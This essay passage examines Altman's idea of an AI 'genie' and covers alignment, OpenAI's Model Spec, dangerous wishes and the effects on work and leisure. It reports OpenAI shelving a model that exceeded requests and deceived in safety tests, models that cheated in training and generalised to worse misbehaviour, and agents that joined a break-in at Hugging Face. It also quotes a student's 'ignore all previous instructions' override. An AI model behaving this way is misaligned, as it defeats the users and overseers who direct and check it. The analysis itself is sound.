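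OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, where it would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). A genie needs that independence, but a model that works independently has more room to exceed its instructions than one that stops every few minutes to ask permission.

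The decision can support either side. OpenAI, a leading company, built a model in autumn 2026 that did not reliably stay within a request, even after months of giving alignment extra attention. But it found the problem in its own tests and gave up a launch as a result. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. That is an encouraging turnaround in about seven weeks, although a low cheating rate doesn't prove that OpenAI has fixed the deception.

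### What alignment training can and can't do

Besides testing models and holding some back, developers can train them to behave better. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of older Claude models, that some kinds of alignment training carry over to situations very unlike the training. In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test built from fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting under temptation. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why.

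The researchers also tried the more obvious method of training directly on cases like those in the test. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. This was the proxy problem again, now in the alignment work itself, because the developer wanted good behaviour but optimised a test of it. Explaining the reasons for a rule seems to have taught the model something more general than examples of the rule did.

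Models can generalise from bad lessons too. Faisal notes that, as Anthropic reported in August, models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A developer who leaves an exploitable grader in training may therefore get a model that games the grader and also misbehaves in worse ways.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing what usually happens, which is consistent with the May results showing that the right training could transfer in particular experiments. The team's work would matter less if training alone were enough, but the post is still a frank admission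 about Anthropic's own product.

Poor generalisation is a bigger problem for a genie than for almost any other product. A company can train and test a tax-return AI on tax returns, but a system that takes "any wish" will receive requests that nobody foresaw, and will often have to use new tools and work for longer stretches than it did in training. Its good behaviour has to carry over to all of these cases. The evidence from 2026 is that it carries over partly, that some methods do this much better than others, and that developers can't yet tell in advance how far it will go. Even if the system always did what each user meant, that would leave open what happens when one person's wish harms somebody else.

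### Altman on the pace of development

By September 2026 Altman was paying a lot of attention to alignment. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that people can control the model, monitor it and keep it aligned with what they intend. He called the Hugging Face break-in the company's biggest wake-up call. He said he still believed the technology could transform people's lives for the better, "but we will not put the world in harm's ..."

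Altman also told Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. He mentioned a pact with other companies to slow down while safety work catches up. In early September he had told Axios that he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

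In July, Altman's claim sounded like one about capability, which has been improving on a fairly regular trend. If the genie's arrival now depends mainly on alignment research, it is harder to say how close it is, because nobody can plot progress in that research as neatly. A model able to grant a wish could still stay in the laboratory for months, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

OpenAI has acted on the principle at least twice, when it paused training after the break-in and when it dropped the October launch. Both decisions lost it time against competitors. Altman told Shontell that selling shares to the public would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen before 2027, which postpones one source of pressure to release models sooner. But somebody has to judge whether a safety case is credible, and OpenAI did so itself in both decisions.

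## Who chooses the wishes

When OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, it made the choice for everyone who might have used the model. Few people would object, given the test results. But the decision fits awkwardly with the idea that people will decide for themselves what to ask of the genie. Altman has defended that idea in much more detail than he has described the genie itself.

### Altman's case against control by a few

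On Relentless, Morse asked how OpenAI decides which problems to take on. According to 茄子's transcript, Altman answered that power in the world should be more dispersed, and that one of the biggest AI risks he now worries about is "AI authoritarianism", in which a few people or companies decide that they need to control the world. His remedy is the plan to make AI cheap and available to everyone.

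He also argued from history that every sacrifice of freedom for security has done humanity long-term harm, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, a Cypriot report that draws on Business Insider. OpenAI's goal is therefore to let society use the technology "as it wishes".

This isn't always true. Speed limits, drug trials and explosives licensing all limit freedom somewhat, and most people wouldn't give them up. The claim is more convincing about emergency powers, which governments often keep after the emergency has passed. A company that alone controlled very capable AI would be an extreme case, because anyone trying to take that power back would face much better AI than their own.

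Altman developed the argument on David Senra's podcast in August. 冷眸 reports that he fears both that AI will become so capable that people lose control of it and that efforts to prevent this will concentrate power in a few companies, models or individuals. According to SiliconANGLE, he described people so nervous about the dangers that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which the site took as a veiled reference to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Altman instead wanted people to "deeply control the future", with society and the models evolving together.

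In October he told John Collison on Cheeky Pint that he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than a single AI with an IQ of a trillion. As Parekh (2026) summarises the argument in *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*, Altman thinks society is robust, despite its flaws, because many people collaborate and keep each other in check. He used to worry that AI would tend towards one central mind, but teams of agents now look more promising to him.

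Whether many AIs can keep each other in check depends on how different they are. Suppose five systems each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous action. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will all miss it one time in ten, so the other four add no protection. A trillion agents built on a handful of models could likewise provide only a handful of independent checks. The Hugging Face break-in is a discouraging precedent, since hundreds of agents joined in despite recognising that it was wrong.

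According to Parekh, Altman said that sealed environments and monitoring work up to a point, but people will eventually need real confidence that the models are aligned and want humans to stay in control.

Altman has also thought about how humanity could choose together. In 2024 he told Debora Spar of Harvard Business School that he liked the thought experiment of an AI that talks with every person for a couple of hours about their values. *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (Confino, 2024) explains that the AI would use these billions of conversations to work out what would benefit the public as a whole, though it couldn't make everybody happy. The New Atlantis traces the idea back to 2016, when Altman said OpenAI wanted a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board.

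Even a perfect record of everyone's values wouldn't determine the first wish. Suppose three people rank three candidates for it:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | A cure for cancer | Clean energy | A tutor for every child |
| Ben | Clean energy | A tutor for every child | A cure for cancer |
| Chloe | A tutor for every child | A cure for cancer | Clean energy |

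Ana and Chloe both prefer the cure to clean energy. Ana and Ben prefer clean energy to tutors, and Ben and Chloe prefer tutors to the cure. So whichever wish wins, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions.

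Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, which an AI could learn by talking with them for hours. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh Ana's strong feelings against Ben's mild ones. Whoever designed the conversation and the formula would hold much of the power that Altman wants to spread.

### Where the user ranks

OpenAI currently decides what its models may do, mainly through a public rulebook called the Model Spec. Its usage policies cover what people may do with its products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated 27 October, gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override conflicting lower-level ones.

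| Level | Who sets it | Can the user change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | No |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec and its policies or in messages to the model | No |
| Developer | The business that builds an application on the model, with some defaults from OpenAI | No |
| User | The person using the application, with some defaults from OpenAI | Yes, explicitly |
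| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | Yes, even by implication |

The root rules are mostly prohibitions on things like helping with catastrophic attacks, causing direct physical harm to people and breaking the law. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

OpenAI has updated the Spec since then, including a larger revision on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds that the order of authority is still fundamentally the same. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates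 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Within those boundaries, OpenAI gives users a lot of freedom. To avoid being paternalistic, it places as many rules as it can at the lowest level. It wants the model to help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company, for example. The model may not pursue its own goals or try to raise OpenAI's revenue. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the right answer is that the free plan may still be enough.

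Developers have more power over users than the phrase "any wish" suggests. In another example, a developer tells the model to tutor a 14- or 15-year-old in algebra without giving away answers. When the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the model offers a hint instead. OpenAI expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors, but a student whose school picked the tutor can't easily switch. Users may not see the developer's instructions or OpenAI's, so they may not know who blocked their wish.

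The order of authority works less well when two users disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben share an agent planning a dinner. Ana tells it to book Friday, and an hour later Ben tells it to book Saturday. Both are users, so the agent follows the later message and books Saturday. If Ana then repeats her request, it switches back to Friday. This rule makes sense when one person changes their mind, but when two people disagree, it lets whoever writes last decide.

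Some of OpenAI's other rules would help here. The model should notice conflicts and ask before it does anything costly. For longer jobs, it should agree a "scope of autonomy" with the user, which sets out what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop. Only the original user or the developer can approve a change to that scope. If Ana started the job and set a limit of $200, Ben can't raise it to $400. The developer could also avoid the problem by telling the model that the account holder decides.

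If Ana and Ben are instead strangers whose separate agents both want the last table in a restaurant, the order of authority can't settle who gets it, because it only ranks instructions within a single conversation. Each agent should try to get the table for its own user. The restaurant will probably give it to whoever asks first, which favours someone who can afford an agent that checks every minute over someone whose agent checks every hour.

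### When a wish harms somebody else

Now suppose that Carl owns a café and asks his agent to take customers from Dana, who owns the one across the street.

No rule stops the agent from suggesting a better menu and lower prices, even though Dana may lose her livelihood. If Carl asks it to break into her booking system and cancel her reservations, a root rule applies and the agent should refuse. Neither Carl nor the application's developer can change that rule.

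The order of authority is less reassuring for wishes that are legal but harm someone else. Carl might ask the agent to offer free lunches to every nearby office on the day Dana reopens after a fire, which would be very hard on her. OpenAI wants models to favour approaches that cause little disruption to users and to everyone else, and in the 2025 version this was a root rule. Mowshowitz points out that the 2026 version moved it down to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. (According to the AI model he consulted, this made no practical difference, given what users could already do.) Carl can therefore tell the agent to go ahead, unless a higher rule forbids it.

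Dana has no authority over Carl's agent. If she emails it and asks it to stop, her message counts as outside material, like a web page. The agent may consider what she wants, but it doesn't have to obey her. OpenAI has a good reason for this rule: without it, any stranger could take over an agent by sending it an email. But Dana then has to rely on the law, OpenAI's rules and Carl's conscience. In Altman's world of a trillion AIs, she would also have her own agent, although it might not be as good as Carl's.

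The rules should produce these results, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wouldn't have refused the booking system.

### Limits before anyone types a request

Developers also limit wishes by choosing which abilities to train. On Cheeky Pint, Altman and Collison discussed serious security flaws that models had found in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Collison asked whether training models specifically to find such flaws had been a mistake. Altman replied that the public had a point in asking, "who asked for this?" He was disappointed that his field had not explained why the benefits were worth the dangers, and imagined a listener who expects to have no job or any "control, or choice, or freedom of my future".

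That is a candid answer from someone who wants people to decide how AI develops. OpenAI, not its users, chose to make models good at hacking, and Hugging Face bore the consequences.

Companies then decide which finished models to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. During a pause like this, the people with access to the most powerful models are mostly those who built them. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research, which will slightly narrow the gap between what its staff and outsiders can use.

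Governments have started to take part too. The week of the genie interview, Altman was preparing to show OpenAI's newest model to the Trump administration, and US export controls interrupted the Center for AI Safety's test of Claude Fable 5 that summer. In 2024 Altman told Spar that in a well-functioning society, building advanced AI would be a government project. *Our principles* says OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

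OpenAI also writes there that it can imagine having to temporarily trade away some of people's empowerment. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim that giving up freedom for safety always does harm in the long run. He could reply that the sacrifice would be temporary. OpenAI does promise to be open about when and why its principles change, but people who take emergency powers usually make such promises too.

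Even without these rules, computing power is scarce, as Sora's users found out, and wishes cost money. At the Center for AI Safety's limit of $150 per freelance project, someone who gave an agent one project every week could spend $7,800 a year. If Altman is right that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, then a year later the same work would cost $780, which many more people could afford. By then, though, a better model would probably have replaced this one as the most expensive.

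### Dangerous wishes

Altman tends to write and speak as if people in general will do the wishing, but some individuals would wish for terrible things. OpenAI has about a billion users. If one in a million of them wanted to kill many people, that would be 1,000 people. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would leave ten with a very capable assistant. Both rates are invented, and most would-be attackers would fail for other reasons, such as lacking a laboratory. But the usual argument for letting people make their own mistakes doesn't extend to engineered pandemics, because a society might not survive even one, though it can easily absorb ten million bad business plans.

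Amodei's essays are the most prominent argument for limits along these lines. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether our institutions were mature enough to wield it. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for the whole industry to slow progress in capabilities so that work on preventing the main dangers could keep up. He named those dangers as cyberattacks, bioterrorism, loss of control and economic disruption.

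Part 2 is more specific about who should do what. Amodei argues there that the size of the risk depends on choices. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place and how well it tests them. He proposes principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes in turn:

- developers would have to assess the risks of their models
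- models would undergo testing and audits
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees
- a speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- the industry would pace its progress at the frontier

None of this lets Anthropic or a government choose what people ask for. Nearly all of it applies to companies before they release a model to the public. The charge of AI authoritarianism therefore fits it much less well than it would fit a proposal to let one trusted company run the technology.

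In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

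Burnham and Altman both want humans in control. Burnham's proposals rely on governments and inspectors, who could overrule a particular user, while Altman mostly means users, and society acting through them. If every agent did exactly what its user said, that could satisfy Altman's slogan and still leave nobody able to stop a disaster.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. The objection applies equally to OpenAI, which writes its own root rules and benefits from wide access to its products.

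Altman's main reply to the case for central limits is that society learns to live with a technology by using it. 冷眸 reports that Altman would rather release AI systems, have companies report incidents and keep fixing what goes wrong than try to predict everything in a laboratory. He cites the safe use of ChatGPT by about a billion people as evidence that this works.

Correcting problems after release has worked for harms that appear early and are reversible. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, people complain and OpenAI corrects it. The same method is much less attractive for a biological weapon, because people might already be in the hospital when OpenAI first learns of the problem. ChatGPT's record also comes mostly from models less capable than the ones now causing concern.

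Altman isn't as far from Amodei as his language about authoritarianism suggests. Karpf reports that Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI's root rules forbid help with weapons of mass destruction, whatever the user wants. A company can refuse everyone a short list of wishes and still give wide access to everything else. Altman does have good reason to fear an arrangement that grants every wish to a few people and very little to everyone else.

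OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more sharply about models whose weights anyone can download. According to Politis, OpenAI joined Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Google and others in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-source AI, and Anthropic didn't sign. Downloadable models are probably the strongest protection against control by a few companies. They are also the hardest to limit, because a user with the right skills can train the refusals out of them, and no company can take the copies back.

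### Wishes that don't start with the user

All of this assumes that people know what they want and ask for it, but the overnight assistant Altman described in July would propose the tasks itself.

OpenAI's rules let the model suggest actions but not take them unasked. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may offer advice, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the 2026 version in which OpenAI writes that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of that regret as a decision the user has already made.

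Approval can still become a formality. OpenAI warns in the Spec that if an agent asks for too many confirmations, people may get used to accepting everything. And an assistant that considered 1,000 possible tasks overnight and showed its user five in the morning would have rejected the other 995 without the user seeing them. The user could ask for something else, but would have to think of it first.

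Ordinary conversation with AI can also change what people want. Altman told Tyler Cowen in October 2025 that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than a deliberate takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler).

There is good evidence that deliberate persuasion works. Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Models optimised for maximum persuasion shifted people's ratings by about 16 points on average. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added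 very little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

The study tested models that were set up to persuade, so it can't show how much an ordinary assistant changes people's minds by accident. People may also hold their views on a political issue less firmly than their plans for their own lives. But the study suggests that influence over users depends heavily on how a developer trains and instructs a model, which users can't see. Someone whose assistant had talked them into a wish would still type the request themselves, and would probably think the wish was their own idea.

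## What people would do once their wishes are granted

In RT en Español's version, Altman ended the genie remark with someone whose wish has just come true thinking, "Now what?" He doesn't seem to have answered the question there. He came closest in another part of the interview, about working hours, where he said people will think of something else they want and be busy getting it.

### Why Altman expects people to be busier

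Altman told Morse that technology has long promised people more leisure, but that most of society never got the "four-hour workweek". He added, "I don't expect AI to change that." TechSpot reports that he thinks people already have more leisure and better lives than ever before, but that many still aren't satisfied because "We always want more."

Altman thinks that when a tool makes something easy, people come to expect it, then notice what they still lack or what somebody else has, and start working for that. He called this "a relative game". He also thinks people have a motive that has little to do with rivalry, "the desire to want to be useful to other people". Hola reports that he expects this desire to survive as technology advances. He concluded that in a world with superintelligence, everyone will be much busier than they expected, and that people will still complain about it but "secretly"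 be happy.

If Altman is right, people would ask "Now what?" only briefly before making their next wish. He sounded less relaxed a year earlier, in an interview with the comedian Theo Von. Fortune (2025) wrote that human purpose seemed at times during the interview to be in danger of disappearing, and that Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts but offered a hopeful vision.

OpenAI has also promoted shorter hours. Actionable Futurist's *AI, Superintelligence and the Four-Day Week* (2026) discusses the company's April paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, whose best-known proposal was a 32-hour, four-day week as an "efficiency dividend" from AI. Altman can support this proposal and still forecast that people will be busier, but together the two views imply that shorter hours would have to come from politics or bargaining rather than from the technology alone. Actionable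 Futurist adds that AI tools often intensify work, since people who finish faster get more messages and higher targets. This supports Altman's forecast that people will be "busier", but not that they will be "happy".

Some employers have tried a four-day week without cutting pay. TechSpot cites a study of these trials in which revenue rose 8%, workers' fatigue fell 10% and their stress about 35%. People do seem to benefit from more free time when they give up nothing for it. Altman's claim is about a harder choice, in which more free time means less income or lower standing. TechSpot also objects that he seems to have satisfying careers in mind, and that people in monotonous jobs might gladly work less.

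### Keynes's 15-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the most famous forecast of what people would do once their needs were met in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930). Assuming no major wars and no major increase in population, he predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought most people would still need a little work to feel content, so they would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week.

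Keynes was broadly right about incomes, even though both of his assumptions failed. By most estimates, income per person has risen four- to fivefold in Britain since 1930, and somewhat more in the United States. He was wrong about hours. A full-time week has fallen from about 48 hours to about 40, only a quarter of the way to the 15 he predicted for 2030.

It was hard for both forecasts to come true. To live four times as well while working 15 hours a week instead of 48, people would have to produce 12.8 times as much per hour. If British incomes are 4.5 times what they were in 1930 and the week has shrunk from 48 hours to 40, output per hour is about 5.4 times as high. At that rate, a 15-hour week would pay for about 1.7 times the 1930 standard of living. Nearly everyone works the longer week and has the higher income.

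A simple model shows why higher pay needn't shorten the week. Suppose a person has 112 waking hours a week, works h of them at an hourly wage w, and has satisfaction

U = ln(wh) + b × ln(112 − h)

where b measures how much they value free time. Setting the slope of U with respect to h to zero gives 1/h = b/(112 − h), and so

h = 112/(1 + b)

In this model, the wage doesn't affect how long the person works. If b is 4/3, they work 48 hours a week. A raise lets them afford more time off, but each hour off also costs them more in lost pay, and the two effects cancel exactly. Someone who wanted only a fixed income would cut their week from 48 hours to about 9 if their wage rose to 5.4 times its earlier level. Actual behaviour has been much closer to the first case.

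Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs puts them above others. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable, but expected people to turn to other things once they had met their absolute needs. Altman's "relative game" is the pursuit of relative needs, which Keynes hoped would matter less.

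But human nature can't be the whole explanation. Germans probably want about as much as Americans do, yet they work roughly a quarter less, about 1,340 hours a year or an average of 26 a week. They have longer holidays and more part-time jobs. In many occupations, nobody can choose a 15-hour week at the same hourly rate because employers offer only full-time posts. Some households' incomes have also grown much less than the average. Keynes's forecast looks somewhat better over a lifetime than over a week, because people now study for longer and spend more years retired.

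### A machine that can do the new work too

Altman's argument requires that people be needed to satisfy new wants, as well as that wants be endless. In the past, new wants kept people employed because only people could satisfy many of them. Tractors replaced farmhands but couldn't do the new jobs in offices and hospitals. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, credit the "generality of human capability" for continued employment and rising real wages through earlier waves of technology. A genie that could grant any wish would also have that generality, so although people might still think of new products, the genie would make them.

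Economists' standard reply is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system with a robot can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is faster at both. But in the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could write ten reports, while the person could write only one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the machine to write and the person to cook.

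The person keeps a job, but the price of machine time limits their pay. Nobody will pay more for the meal than it would cost to have the machine cook it, which is a tenth of the machine's hourly price. If an hour of machine time costs $50, the person can earn at most $5 for an hour's cooking. If it costs $5, they can earn at most 50 cents. Altman's plan for cheap, abundant AI would therefore lower that limit. The 50 cents would buy more than it does today because goods made by AI would also be cheaper, though land might not be.

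The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Railways at first created more work for horses, which hauled goods to and from stations, but trucks and tractors later took over nearly all their work. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920 and about three million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can vote, own shares and demand part of what the machines produce. These are ways to get an income without a job, so they don't support the prediction that everyone will be busier at work.

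Altman's view is most convincing for things people want specifically from other people. Computers have played better chess than the world champion for decades, and people still watch human players. Competition for rank could also keep people busy, since a genie can't put everyone first, but it is much less clear that this would make them happy. If ten colleagues each work an extra hour to get ahead, they may all lose that hour and still be ranked in the same order as before.

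### Young workers in 2026

So far, employers have mostly responded to AI by hiring fewer young people, though the evidence even for that is mixed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used American payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025.

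Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose about 6%. Employment of young people fell mainly in jobs where AI replaces human tasks, and was flat or rising in jobs where AI mostly helps people do their tasks. The researchers suggest that AI is good at the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what new graduates have, and worse at what people learn through practice.

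*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, found a similar pattern in French hiring. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at about 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations.

| Young workers, change since November 2022 | Exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
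| --- | --- | --- |
| US employment, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| French permanent hires, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| French permanent contracts ending, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | −23% | −6% |

The last row makes the drop in hiring in France less alarming, because employers have fewer vacancies to fill if fewer young people leave their jobs. Firms that reported using AI intensively also had similar total employment to other firms. But a first job is still harder to find when fewer people leave theirs.

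A November study by Statistics Canada suggests that young people may find it harder to get work but that AI isn't necessarily the reason, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). In January, Statistics Canada's Mehdi and Frenette had found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that employment generally grew from late 2022 to December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

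The American researchers are also cautious about causes. The gap they found shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some differences in trend began before ChatGPT. But Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the effect remains when he excludes the entire tech industry. AI probably explains part of the American gap, but nobody knows how much.

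This evidence can't show what a much stronger system would do. The American data end in June and the French data in March, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the economy has been slow to adopt even the older models. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, says studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it. The most useful clue is the split between occupations where AI replaces workers and those where it helps them. A system that needed less help from people would presumably move more occupations, including those of experienced workers, into the first group. But no one has observed such a system, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that they don't know whether even the present pattern will accelerate,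 stabilise or reverse.

The studies also measure jobs and hires, not hours worked or contentment, so they can't test Altman's prediction that people will be busier and secretly happy.

### Bostrom on effort that nothing requires

Nick Bostrom, who had earlier sorted AI systems into oracles, genies and sovereigns, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would live for if machines could do everything. He imagines a "solved world" in which technology is about as good as it can get and societies are peaceful and share their wealth well. He therefore sets aside how people without wages would pay for their wishes.

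Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, and people fill their days with exercise, gardening and their children. Deep redundancy also removes the practical reasons for many of those activities. A drug could keep someone as fit as running does, and a machine that knew their taste could choose their furniture better than they could. It might also look after their child more skilfully. "Now what?" is much harder to answer under deep redundancy, because taking up a hobby, the usual answer, has lost part of its point too.

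Bostrom doesn't conclude that life there would be empty, because pleasure and rich experience don't depend on being useful, and some activities are worth doing for their own sake. People can also adopt artificial purposes. Bostrom draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole themselves, with a club, so a genie could not grant that wish by dropping the ball in and could only coach them.

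Other people can also give a person such purposes. If a grandmother wants her granddaughter to sing at her birthday, a machine can't take the granddaughter's place, even if it sings flawlessly. This kind of purpose is close to Altman's desire to be useful to others, and it would remain even if nobody needed anyone else's labour.

Purposes like these might not be enough. Someone who runs marathons for their health and to raise money for a hospital would lose both reasons if wishes could provide the health and the money, and would have to run for the sake of running. Retired people often manage well without having to work, but they live among people who still need things from them. A person might also be able to wish never to feel bored, which would remove Altman's strange feeling but wouldn't give them anything to do.

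Elsewhere in the interview, according to 茄子's transcript, Altman quoted the investor Naval Ravikant, who said that if you had a remote control that could fast-forward your life, your life would be over. Altman took this to mean that even boring or painful stretches are far better than no experience at all. He was talking about founders' bad days and didn't connect the idea with the genie, but a machine that takes people straight from a wish to its result would skip many of the same stretches.
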